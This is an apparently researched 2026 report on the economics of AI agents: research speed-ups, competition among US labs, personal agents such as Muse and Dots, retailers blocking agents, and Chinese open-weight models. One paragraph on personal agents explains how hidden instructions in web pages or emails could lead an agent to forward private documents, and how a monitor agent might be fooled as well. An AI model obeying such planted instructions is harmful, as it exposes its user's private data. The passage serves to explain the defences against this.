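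The answer depends on how much agents speed up research. AI research needs experiments as well as people, and experiments need compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Agents can design more experiments, but they still have to wait for chips to run them on. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relationship held at higher levels, making them four times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's estimate of less than double.

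Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival and its agents make its research 20% faster. After a year, its lead will have grown by 2.4 months if the rival hasn't sped up, but by only 1.2 months if the rival's agents make its research 10% faster. The rival can cancel out that smaller gain by copying a few good ideas. At today's estimated speeds, the loop could slowly widen a lead but probably could not make it permanent. If agents came to do nearly all of the research, the difference in speed could become much larger.

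OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its own progress. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. In May, agents still ran for less total time than people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, and the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000.

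Kahn describes the first figure as three days of research output for every human day, but it measures running time, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown. Agents did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

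*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI) reports that the value of researchers' agent use at those prices has recently doubled about every month. That cannot continue for long, because after a year the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of model output a day. The trend shows that researchers find agents worth using, especially when compute is scarce, but it doesn't show how much faster researchers make discoveries with them.

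According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If weak links limit growth, as some economists argue, the tasks agents do badly will increasingly determine the pace of progress.

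In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research, although agents had automated some parts of it. According to The News International, AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases.

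These statements could both be true, because AI could save Google's engineers a lot of time on particular steps without greatly changing the pace of the whole process. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster research. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about 50 days, but 财联社 describes them as differently tuned, some for speed and some for deeper research, so they are not successive generations. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the report's finding, and was speaking while investors worried about Alphabet's spending. The report is better evidence of the pace of research up to October, though it cannot rule out a speed-up since then.

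### How long leads have lasted

Leads among public models have been short so far. According to FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each debuted in first place on a widely used index of model quality, with Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead by four points. Google then went more than seven months without releasing a new model in its top class. By the end of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on the index, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

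Google caught up in one release, less than a month after Astra came out. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, also gives Argon a score of 53. Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task as Astra, and at its full price it would cost about 20% more to run. Still, if OpenAI's early access to Astra gave it a large advantage in research, that advantage did not keep Google from matching Astra's score.

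Spending has not determined which company leads either. Anthropic's bill for cloud compute in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. In a contest between the two, the model would give Anthropic a 29% chance of winning, yet by July 2026 Anthropic had the higher revenue. One result does not refute a probabilistic model, but it suggests that a company can make up for a smaller budget with better research or a better choice of product. Anthropic concentrated on coding, which turned out to be where customers would pay the most.

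Open-weight models follow the leaders closely too. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, the best of them trails the best closed models by six to seven months. Epoch AI has also found that frontier capabilities generally become widely available in less than a year.

The leading AI company keeps changing, but even a short lead can be very profitable. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Lower prices and different markets explain some of this gap, but it still suggests that customers pay far more for the best current model than for one a few months behind.

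Whether the prize is permanent affects the reason to race more than the amount of spending. If ten yearly prizes of $100 billion replaced the single $1 trillion prize, each of the four firms would spend $18.75 billion a year, or the same $187.5 billion over ten years. But a firm could skip a year and come back, as Google roughly did, while a firm that sits out the contest for one permanent prize loses the whole prize.

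A company that believes leads will stay short can therefore risk waiting for a while, provided it keeps the money, chips and staff it needs to rejoin the race. A company that expects the feedback loop to make some future lead permanent can't take that risk, because it doesn't know which lead that will be. Rankings of released models offer limited reassurance, since they leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof from an unreleased model that it called "significantly more capable". So although Google had matched the best model OpenAI was selling, OpenAI may have been using a better one.

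## The American labs and technology companies

Google matched OpenAI's best public model in the autumn but did not take over OpenAI's business. To sell agents, a company needs a good model, a way to reach customers and enough computing power to serve them. OpenAI and Anthropic are strongest in models. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta already have the users, while Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceX supply much of the computing power. Google comes closest to having all three, with a top model, billions of users and its own chips. Most of the others have to buy what they lack from a competitor.

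### Companies that lead on models

OpenAI sells separate agents for programming, office work and personal errands. Codex writes software. ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, searches a user's connected apps and files and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). It can also run on a schedule or start when something changes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes OpenAI's advice to begin with a task the user knows well, such as working out why a month's spending missed its budget. This is sensible because someone who knows the task can check the result quickly. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, handle errands such as booking tickets.

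OpenAI's other major asset is ChatGPT's audience, which had passed 900 million people a week by February 2026. About 250 million people a week now use its voice mode, and OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). OpenAI can therefore offer a new agent to a huge existing audience, but most of these people pay nothing, and agents cost far more to run than chatbots. OpenAI is also struggling to reach a $20 billion funding target, even after lowering both the target and its asking valuation, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

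Anthropic has concentrated on selling to businesses. Its coding agent, Claude Code, brought in many of its customers. In January 2026 the company released Claude Cowork, which does similar work on office files for people who don't program. Coding was a good place to start because developers can run a program to see whether it works, and because Anthropic's own researchers could use the product every day.

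Anthropic has no operating system, office suite or cloud platform, and far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, so it relies heavily on cloud marketplaces to reach customers. Forlini notes that Anthropic runs its models on four types of chip, while OpenAI depends largely on Nvidia's. A company that can move its work between chips can use whatever capacity is available and bargain harder over price. Even so, Anthropic's filing lists failure to secure enough compute as a major risk.

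### Companies that already have the users

Google's Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and billions of people use Google's search engine, its Android phones and its Chrome browser. In January 2026 Google gave Chrome an agent that can fill in forms and compare prices across websites. Google's agents can also use the information already in a user's Gmail and Google Calendar.

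Google earns most of its money from advertising, and agents could reduce that income. A person who searches for a hotel sees several ads, but may see none if they ask an agent to book one. Google could slow this change by holding its own agent back, but that would only help if Meta and OpenAI held theirs back too.

Microsoft has the strongest position in offices, but its wide distribution has not guaranteed sales of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, which employers must pay extra for. In January 2026, more than two years after Copilot went on sale, Microsoft reported 15 million paid users, roughly 3% of the about 450 million people whose employers pay for its office software. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks that it developed with Anthropic.

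Apple controls what software can do on an iPhone. It generally does not let one app operate another, so an outside company's agent usually has to use a browser on a remote computer instead. Apple could give its own assistant, Siri, much more direct access. But Apple has no leading model, and in January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of Siri on Google's Gemini. Its App Store also helps competitors find users. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, soon became the top free iPhone app in the US.

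Meta has about 3.9 billion users across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its other services. Its agent works inside WhatsApp, so people can message it as they would a friend. Meta's models have been a weakness. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the model "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Wang was describing his own company's product, and two months earlier Meta had been competing on price, with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

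Meta also has to persuade people to trust it with their email. The same Fortune article describes Instagram users' anger after Meta let people alter others' public photos with AI without asking permission. An agent needs much more sensitive access than a photo tool, so a poor reputation for privacy could hurt Meta more with agents than it has in social media.

### Companies that supply the computing power

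Nvidia sells chips to almost every company in the race, so it earns money whoever wins. Its main weakness is that a few very large customers buy most of its chips and are trying to rely on them less. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and in June 2026 OpenAI unveiled one called Jalapeño for running its models.

Amazon rents out computing power through the world's largest cloud business. It has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic uses its chips. Amazon's own models have been much less prominent than either lab's, but it owns the online store where many people would want an agent to shop, which gives it an unusual kind of power over other companies' agents.

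SpaceX entered the business in February 2026 by merging with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and an operating profit of $431 million. The division spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the same quarter.

Much of the growth came from leasing data centres to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's lease alone could bring in up to $3.75 billion a quarter, half of the division's revenue. SpaceX's own agent, Grok Bot, earns far less, with 800,000 paid weekly users in early October. Its plans cost $30, $100 or $200 a month, according to Le Fil IA's *Elon Musk l'admet, le modèle économique de l'IA Grok est mort* (2026), an automated summary of a ZDNET France report. If all 800,000 users had paid for the whole quarter, they would have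 brought in $72 million to $480 million, or 1% to 6% of the division's revenue.

SpaceX therefore has to choose between running its own agent and renting the same chips to its competitors. Musk plans to divide the compute equally. He told analysts that next year a data centre might pay for itself in six months. At that rate, using $1 billion of chips for Grok Bot would mean giving up about $2 billion a year in rent. Grok Bot would have to earn more than that, or improve SpaceX's later position enough to justify the loss.

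### Suppliers that are also competitors

The companies that supply Anthropic with compute include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also sell AI agents or assistants. Supplying a competitor makes sense for them because they can profit even when a customer chooses Claude. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20. If Anthropic then spent $55 on compute from the same company, the cloud company would collect $75 in total. It would still have to help build and power the data centres, but it could earn this money without making a better model than Claude.

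Many suppliers also own shares in the labs they supply. Google and Amazon were early investors in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft was already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, with about 27% after the lab's restructuring that autumn. An investor with shares in several labs has less reason to care which of them wins, but it can still favour its own products when computing power is scarce.

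Startups that build agents on other companies' models are in a weaker position. If, for example, a lab charges a startup the list price of $10 for the tokens in a coding task and spends $6 running the model, it can sell its own agent's work on the same task for $8 and make $2. A startup that matches that price loses $2. It can survive by offering something the lab doesn't, or by using a cheaper model where the best one isn't necessary.

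A supplier can also stop selling. Windsurf, a maker of coding software, relied on direct access to Claude, which many of its customers wanted. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of that access because OpenAI, its main competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

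Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trains some of its own models and also lets customers use other companies' models. This keeps it from depending on any single supplier, but it has to keep up with labs that spend far more on training. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its own model in October 2025. SpaceX, which has plenty of chips, later bought Anysphere for $60 billion, according to Le Fil IA. The purchase did not end Cursor's shortage of compute, and Cursor now shares a usage allowance with Grok Bot, which has added to the strain and caused billing errors.

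Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large companies, depends less on having a better model. Like Intercom, it charges for results. Much of its work is connecting each agent to the client's records and rules, and a client that changed suppliers would have to repeat that work. A lab could enter the same business, but it would have to do this work for each client.

### The personal agents of autumn 2026

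A personal agent runs errands through its user's accounts. The idea dates back to at least 1994, when the computer scientist Pattie Maes, quoted by Azhar, described software acting as a "personal assistant". In late 2025 the programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free agent that hobbyists could run on their own computers and connect to their email and messages. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Meta modelled its personal agent, Muse, on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*.

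SpaceX launched Grok Bot in August, Meta launched Muse on September 8, and OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later. Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, had already attracted attention with an invitation-only agent that people reach by text message or phone. Muse and Dots each give the user's agent its own cloud computer, so it can keep working when the user's phone is off.

Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel and call customer service. Meta (2026) says that users choose which apps it connects to and how much it can do in each, and can, for instance, let it read their email but not send any. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, and keeps a record of its actions.

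Giving an agent this much access is risky because a web page or email can contain hidden instructions. A message might tell the agent to forward the user's private documents, and the agent might treat this as part of its task. To protect against this, Meta uses a second agent called Sentinel, which allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse also can't see the user's passwords or card number, so an attacker who tricks it could misuse them but not see them. These precautions are sensible, but an attacker who can fool one model may be able to fool both, and users who have approved 50 harmless actions may not read the next request.

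Dots can also browse, send email and make purchases. They sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and Americans approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address so that users can copy it in on conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI has been more careful with bank accounts. The bank connection it added to ChatGPT in May let ChatGPT read balances and transactions but not move money (Quartz, 2026).

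Instinct asks for even broader access. 凤凰网's *14人、估值671亿，造出Meta Muse劲敌* (2026) lists email, messages, calendar, screen, audio and location among the data Instinct can connect to. Instinct makes calls from its own virtual phone. Its agents can also exchange files and arrange plans with the agents of people their user trusts, according to Dotson's *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026).

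Meta's agent, Muse, also handles information about people who never agreed to use an agent. In Meta's own example, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. A user can tell Muse to forget something, but the friends may not know it has the information. Krištopaitytė (2026) discusses this problem in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. Muse's permission settings do little to solve it, because the user controls them.

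Meta says Muse, its personal AI agent, is free for most of what people need. *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse Amid Internal Privacy and Reliability Concerns*, a repost of news coverage, reports paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Instinct charges nothing and has disclosed no revenue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026).

| Agent | Monthly price | Reported uptake |
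|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free, or $20 and $100 for heavier use | 10 million users by October 21 |
| Dots | Included in ChatGPT plans from $20, or from $100 before December 2 | No published figure |
| Grok Bot | $30, $100 or $200 | 800,000 paid weekly users in early October |
| Instinct | Free, by invitation | More than 100,000 users by September |

These numbers measure different things. Muse's 10 million are people in the US and Canada who had set up an account, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), and some may have tried it only once. Grok Bot's 800,000 were paying customers who had used it that week. Muse reached more people, and very quickly, but the figures don't show which agent people rely on more. Investors valued Instinct at $10 billion in September, or up to $100,000 per user, so they must expect it to become much larger.

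Personal agents are harder to justify economically than agents for professionals, because the work they do is worth less. Suppose booking a restaurant takes someone ten minutes and they value their time at $30 an hour. The errand is then worth $5. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and approving the booking takes a minute, it saves the user $3.50 on average, before the cost of running it. On the earlier assumptions about tokens, a 30-step errand would cost about $2 at a top model's prices and a 100-step errand about $10, so only the shorter one would be worth giving to the agent. Ten of these shorter errands would use up the revenue from a $20 subscription.

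Some errands are worth far more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a recently bought television is on sale for $300 less and starts a refund request. But an agent that watches for such savings also uses compute on the days when it finds none.

This helps explain why the sellers complained about costs so soon. In November, Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", in reply to a user whose allowance had run out four days early. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse was costly to run, and Meta expects to make it ten times more efficient within a year. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reports that Instinct was short of computing power.

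A larger audience makes the problem worse. If every Muse user ran one errand a week, at $1 per errand, Meta would spend about $520 million a year on its first 10 million users. If all 3.9 billion people who use its services did the same, it would spend about $200 billion, roughly its entire revenue in 2025. Even with the tenfold improvement, the errands would cost $20 billion. Meta's audience is an advantage only if it can make errands very cheap or earn money from them.

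OpenAI first limited who could use Dots. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature used a lot of compute and that a small launch would show how people used it. In November OpenAI started sending some tasks to smaller models. It says that one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in its own test, LifeVal (Forlini). At that ratio, $20 buys about 40% more of these tasks on Sol than $100 did on Astra. That makes the December price cut plausible, although the comparison leaves out the cost of each Dot's cloud computer. People who already paid $20 for ChatGPT got Dots at no extra charge, so OpenAI gains revenue only if Dots attract new subscribers or keep existing ones from leaving.

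Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta's 2025 revenue was roughly $50 for each of its 3.9 billion users. About a fifth of Muse's users would have to pay $20 a month to match that through subscriptions alone. The share would need to be much higher in the US, where advertisers pay far more to reach each person.

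If too few people subscribe, commissions from shops are the obvious alternative. Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder, has said he does not want to charge users. Azhar points out that a working digital butler stands between its owner and everything they buy. A user can skip a sponsored search result, but may never learn which shops an agent passed over for paying less. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but that policy would still allow it to take commissions.

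Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its website on September 20. It cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse, and Meta refused. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

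The security concern is reasonable, since a shop can't easily tell a helpful agent from a fraudulent one. Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It earned more than $65 billion from advertising in 2025, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of its search results. An agent that goes straight to the best product makes those places less valuable. Amazon doesn't object to all shopping agents, since in April 2025 it began testing its own, Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites for customers.

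Amazon had already gone to court to keep out an agent from Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. It won a temporary ban in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user accesses the site and the agent is only the user's tool (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

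MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Amazon blocked Muse ten days later. The ruling makes it harder for a shop to sue an agent's maker under hacking law, but it does not require the shop to let the agent in. It may also protect Comet better than Muse and Dots, because Comet runs on the user's own computer. Muse and Dots run on computers that Meta and OpenAI control, so another court could decide that those companies, not their users, are accessing the site.

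Other retailers have chosen to cooperate. In January 2026 Google announced a common technical standard for purchases by agents, with Shopify, Walmart and Target among its partners. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates single-use card numbers. Meta also plans to add Shopify's Shop Pay. A smaller shop has more to gain from agents than Amazon does, because an agent might find it when a person would have gone to Amazon out of habit.

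Amazon accounts for around 40% of American online shopping by common estimates, so an agent that can't use it is much less useful for comparing prices or reordering household goods. If Amazon keeps blocking agents, it could push shoppers towards its own assistant, but it could also lose sales to shops that let agents in. The outcome depends on whether people are more attached to their agent or to Amazon. Personal agents have been on general sale for three months, and there is little evidence either way.

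## Chinese companies and other makers of open-weight agents

The strongest competitors to the American labs are Chinese. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own huge consumer apps, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are younger companies that mainly develop models. Many of their best models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run the model on computers of their choice. An American company can therefore build an agent on a Chinese model without paying the developer or sending it any data.

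The revenue figures below are estimates from Epoch AI's October 2026 report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, as summarised by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Company | Leading or recent model | Weights | AI revenue run rate | Monthly users of its AI app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao Seed series | Mostly closed | $4.0 billion | 380 million |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max Preview | Open release planned | $2.4 billion | 170 million |
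| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.8 billion | No figure |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Open, with conditions for large sellers | $1 billion | No figure |
| DeepSeek | V4 series | Open | $1 billion | 130 million |
| Tencent | Hunyuan series | Some open | Not estimated | No figure |

### Agents on phones, in shops and in offices

A similar dispute arose in China nine months before Amazon's with Meta. In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone on which ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping buttons. Within days, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging people out when the agent used it, and ByteDance turned off the agent's ability to use WeChat. Zhipu released the weights of its own phone agent, AutoGLM, the same month. Any phone maker could build on it, but would still need other companies to let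 the agent use their apps.

Alibaba has less of this problem because it owns the marketplace where people shop. In January 2026 it connected its Qwen chatbot to Taobao, its travel service and the payment app Alipay, so users can order and pay for a meal inside the chat. Alibaba already earns advertising fees and commissions on Taobao, so it can profit from a free agent that gets people to shop more. Tencent could do something similar in WeChat, which has more than a billion users and hosts small apps from millions of other businesses. By April, according to Fortune (2026), Chinese technology companies were running workshops on installing OpenClaw, the free agent that Meta later copied.

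All three companies also own office software where an agent can find a user's messages and documents. Nikkei Asia's *US versus China* describes early products from 2025, including a Tencent platform on which businesses build their own agents and ByteDance's Coze, which turns instructions into documents and presentations. The user numbers in the table cover whole chatbot apps, so they don't show how many people use any of these agents.

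### Five sources of income

Epoch AI estimates that six Chinese companies, including MiniMax but not Tencent, together earn about $11 billion a year from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $105 billion, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group's total for a slightly different group of seven Chinese companies is similar, at $10.7 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

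Epoch AI divides the income into consumer apps, access to models, custom work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from other businesses such as cloud computing and advertising.

Consumer apps have many users but earn little. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of the 27.6 million people who used MiniMax's apps each month paid for them, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid that year, so Chinese companies seem no worse at turning users into customers, but they charge less. Zhipu's chatbot subscription costs about $12 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT's.

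Selling access to models is growing much faster. Zhipu's total run rate rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, as the company moved away from custom systems that run on a client's own computers. Those systems earned a gross margin of almost 49% in 2025, but each one needs its own installation and maintenance. Their share of revenue fell from 73.7% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, when Zhipu was selling mostly standard access at a margin of about 25%.

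Indirect income matters most for the large companies, and the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leaves it out. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $7.3 billion, which is three times the figure in the table. With that larger figure, the six companies' total would rise to about 15% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total. ByteDance benefits through advertising. Its video model has made short dramas so cheap to produce that studios released about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. Studios buy advertisements on ByteDance's apps to find viewers for them.

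### Why a company would give away its weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can lose most of the model's sales to other companies. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and put the model on the marketplace OpenRouter. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it. By September 15 there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%.

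Total use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, but Zhipu's traffic fell by 70%. Total use would have had to quadruple for Zhipu to keep the traffic it started with. OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to change suppliers, so this is probably close to the worst case. But DeepSeek receives only an estimated 8% of what customers spend on its models. If that applies to its whole business, customers are spending about $12.5 billion a year on DeepSeek's models, more than all six companies earn. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how widely people use Chinese models.

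Many American businesses won't send their data to a Chinese company, and Zhipu is on a US government list that restricts exports to it. When such a business runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the developer gains a user without losing a sale, because the business wouldn't have paid to use the model on the developer's servers.

A popular model can also attract investors. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, about 50 times its annual revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. A young company may raise far more money after a widely used release than it gives up in sales, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

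Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that open models increase demand for cloud computing, which Alibaba sells. Alibaba benefits from that demand only when people who download its Qwen models run them on its cloud, and most American users don't. The Chinese government also encourages open models as a way to gain influence abroad.

Developers are now looking for ways to release their weights and still get paid. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27 under a licence that requires companies to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue. According to a Reuters report cited by 张, Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from Kimi K3 on their clouds. If Moonshot kept 22% of the traffic, as Zhipu did, and collected 30% of the revenue from the rest, it would receive about 45% of what customers spend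 on the model.

Moonshot may struggle to enforce this. US copyright law generally protects only work made by people, but an automated process produces a model's weights. Moonshot would also have to find out who is selling its model and how much they earn. A company that uses Kimi K3 only for its own work owes Moonshot nothing. Zhipu has reached revenue-sharing agreements with several cloud companies, including Amazon, which began offering GLM-5.3 in October.

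### What the chip shortage does

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the 2025 figure but only about 17% of the estimated $800 billion in the US. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. Alibaba fared better, since it makes some of its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad.

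A developer with too few chips can train a smaller model, run fewer experiments or take longer. But customers won't wait, and agents need far more compute than chatbots. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training. If it uses the other 30% to serve customers and demand doubles, it has to find more chips or cut training by more than 40%, so a successful agent could delay its next model. Open weights ease this problem because American and European hosts can serve the model on chips that the developer could not buy.

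Those hosts need a lot of hardware too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and they would fit on six. A smaller model that performs as well is a large advantage for a company that is short of chips.

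The chip shortage may be easing. Rhodium Group reports rising supplies from the Chinese chip maker SMIC and shipments of Nvidia H200s starting in August, though it warns that new tensions could cut off access again. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made processors, according to Fortune (2026). Most labs have not switched entirely to Chinese chips. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

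Money is also becoming a limit. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated 170 billion yuan of free cash in 2025 but used up 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

### How far Chinese models are behind

Kimi K3's release in July convinced some observers that China had caught up with the US. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The gap had been narrowing before the release. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that US and Chinese models were 6% apart in performance in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).

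Harder agent tests showed a much larger gap. In July, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model given a known vulnerability can develop a working attack from start to finish (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). Kimi K3 also trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 27 points on Cognition's harder test of code changes.

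Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a better guide to the current gap between open-weight and closed models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that the best closed model had reached GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability six to seven months earlier. This is the latest measurement of the gap in months, but it covers only one kind of agent work.

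The lag is similar to an older result for software. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same time horizons as the best models of late 2024. Such a lag matters more now because progress is faster. If the best time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six or seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter to a third as long as the best models can.

Observers also disagree about how Chinese developers have kept up. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of the developers' apparent progress to copying from American models. Interconnects says that GLM-5.3's improvement is "really not a distillation story". This matters for policy because blocking fraudulent accounts would slow a developer that depends on copying but do little to stop one that can train good models itself.

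### Manus

Manus topped the first round of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, even though its makers had not trained a frontier model of their own. The startup Butterfly Effect launched it in early 2025 as a "truly autonomous" agent. It can build websites and turn financial data into presentations, using models from outside companies such as Anthropic (SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026)). Its value was in the scaffold and the product. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

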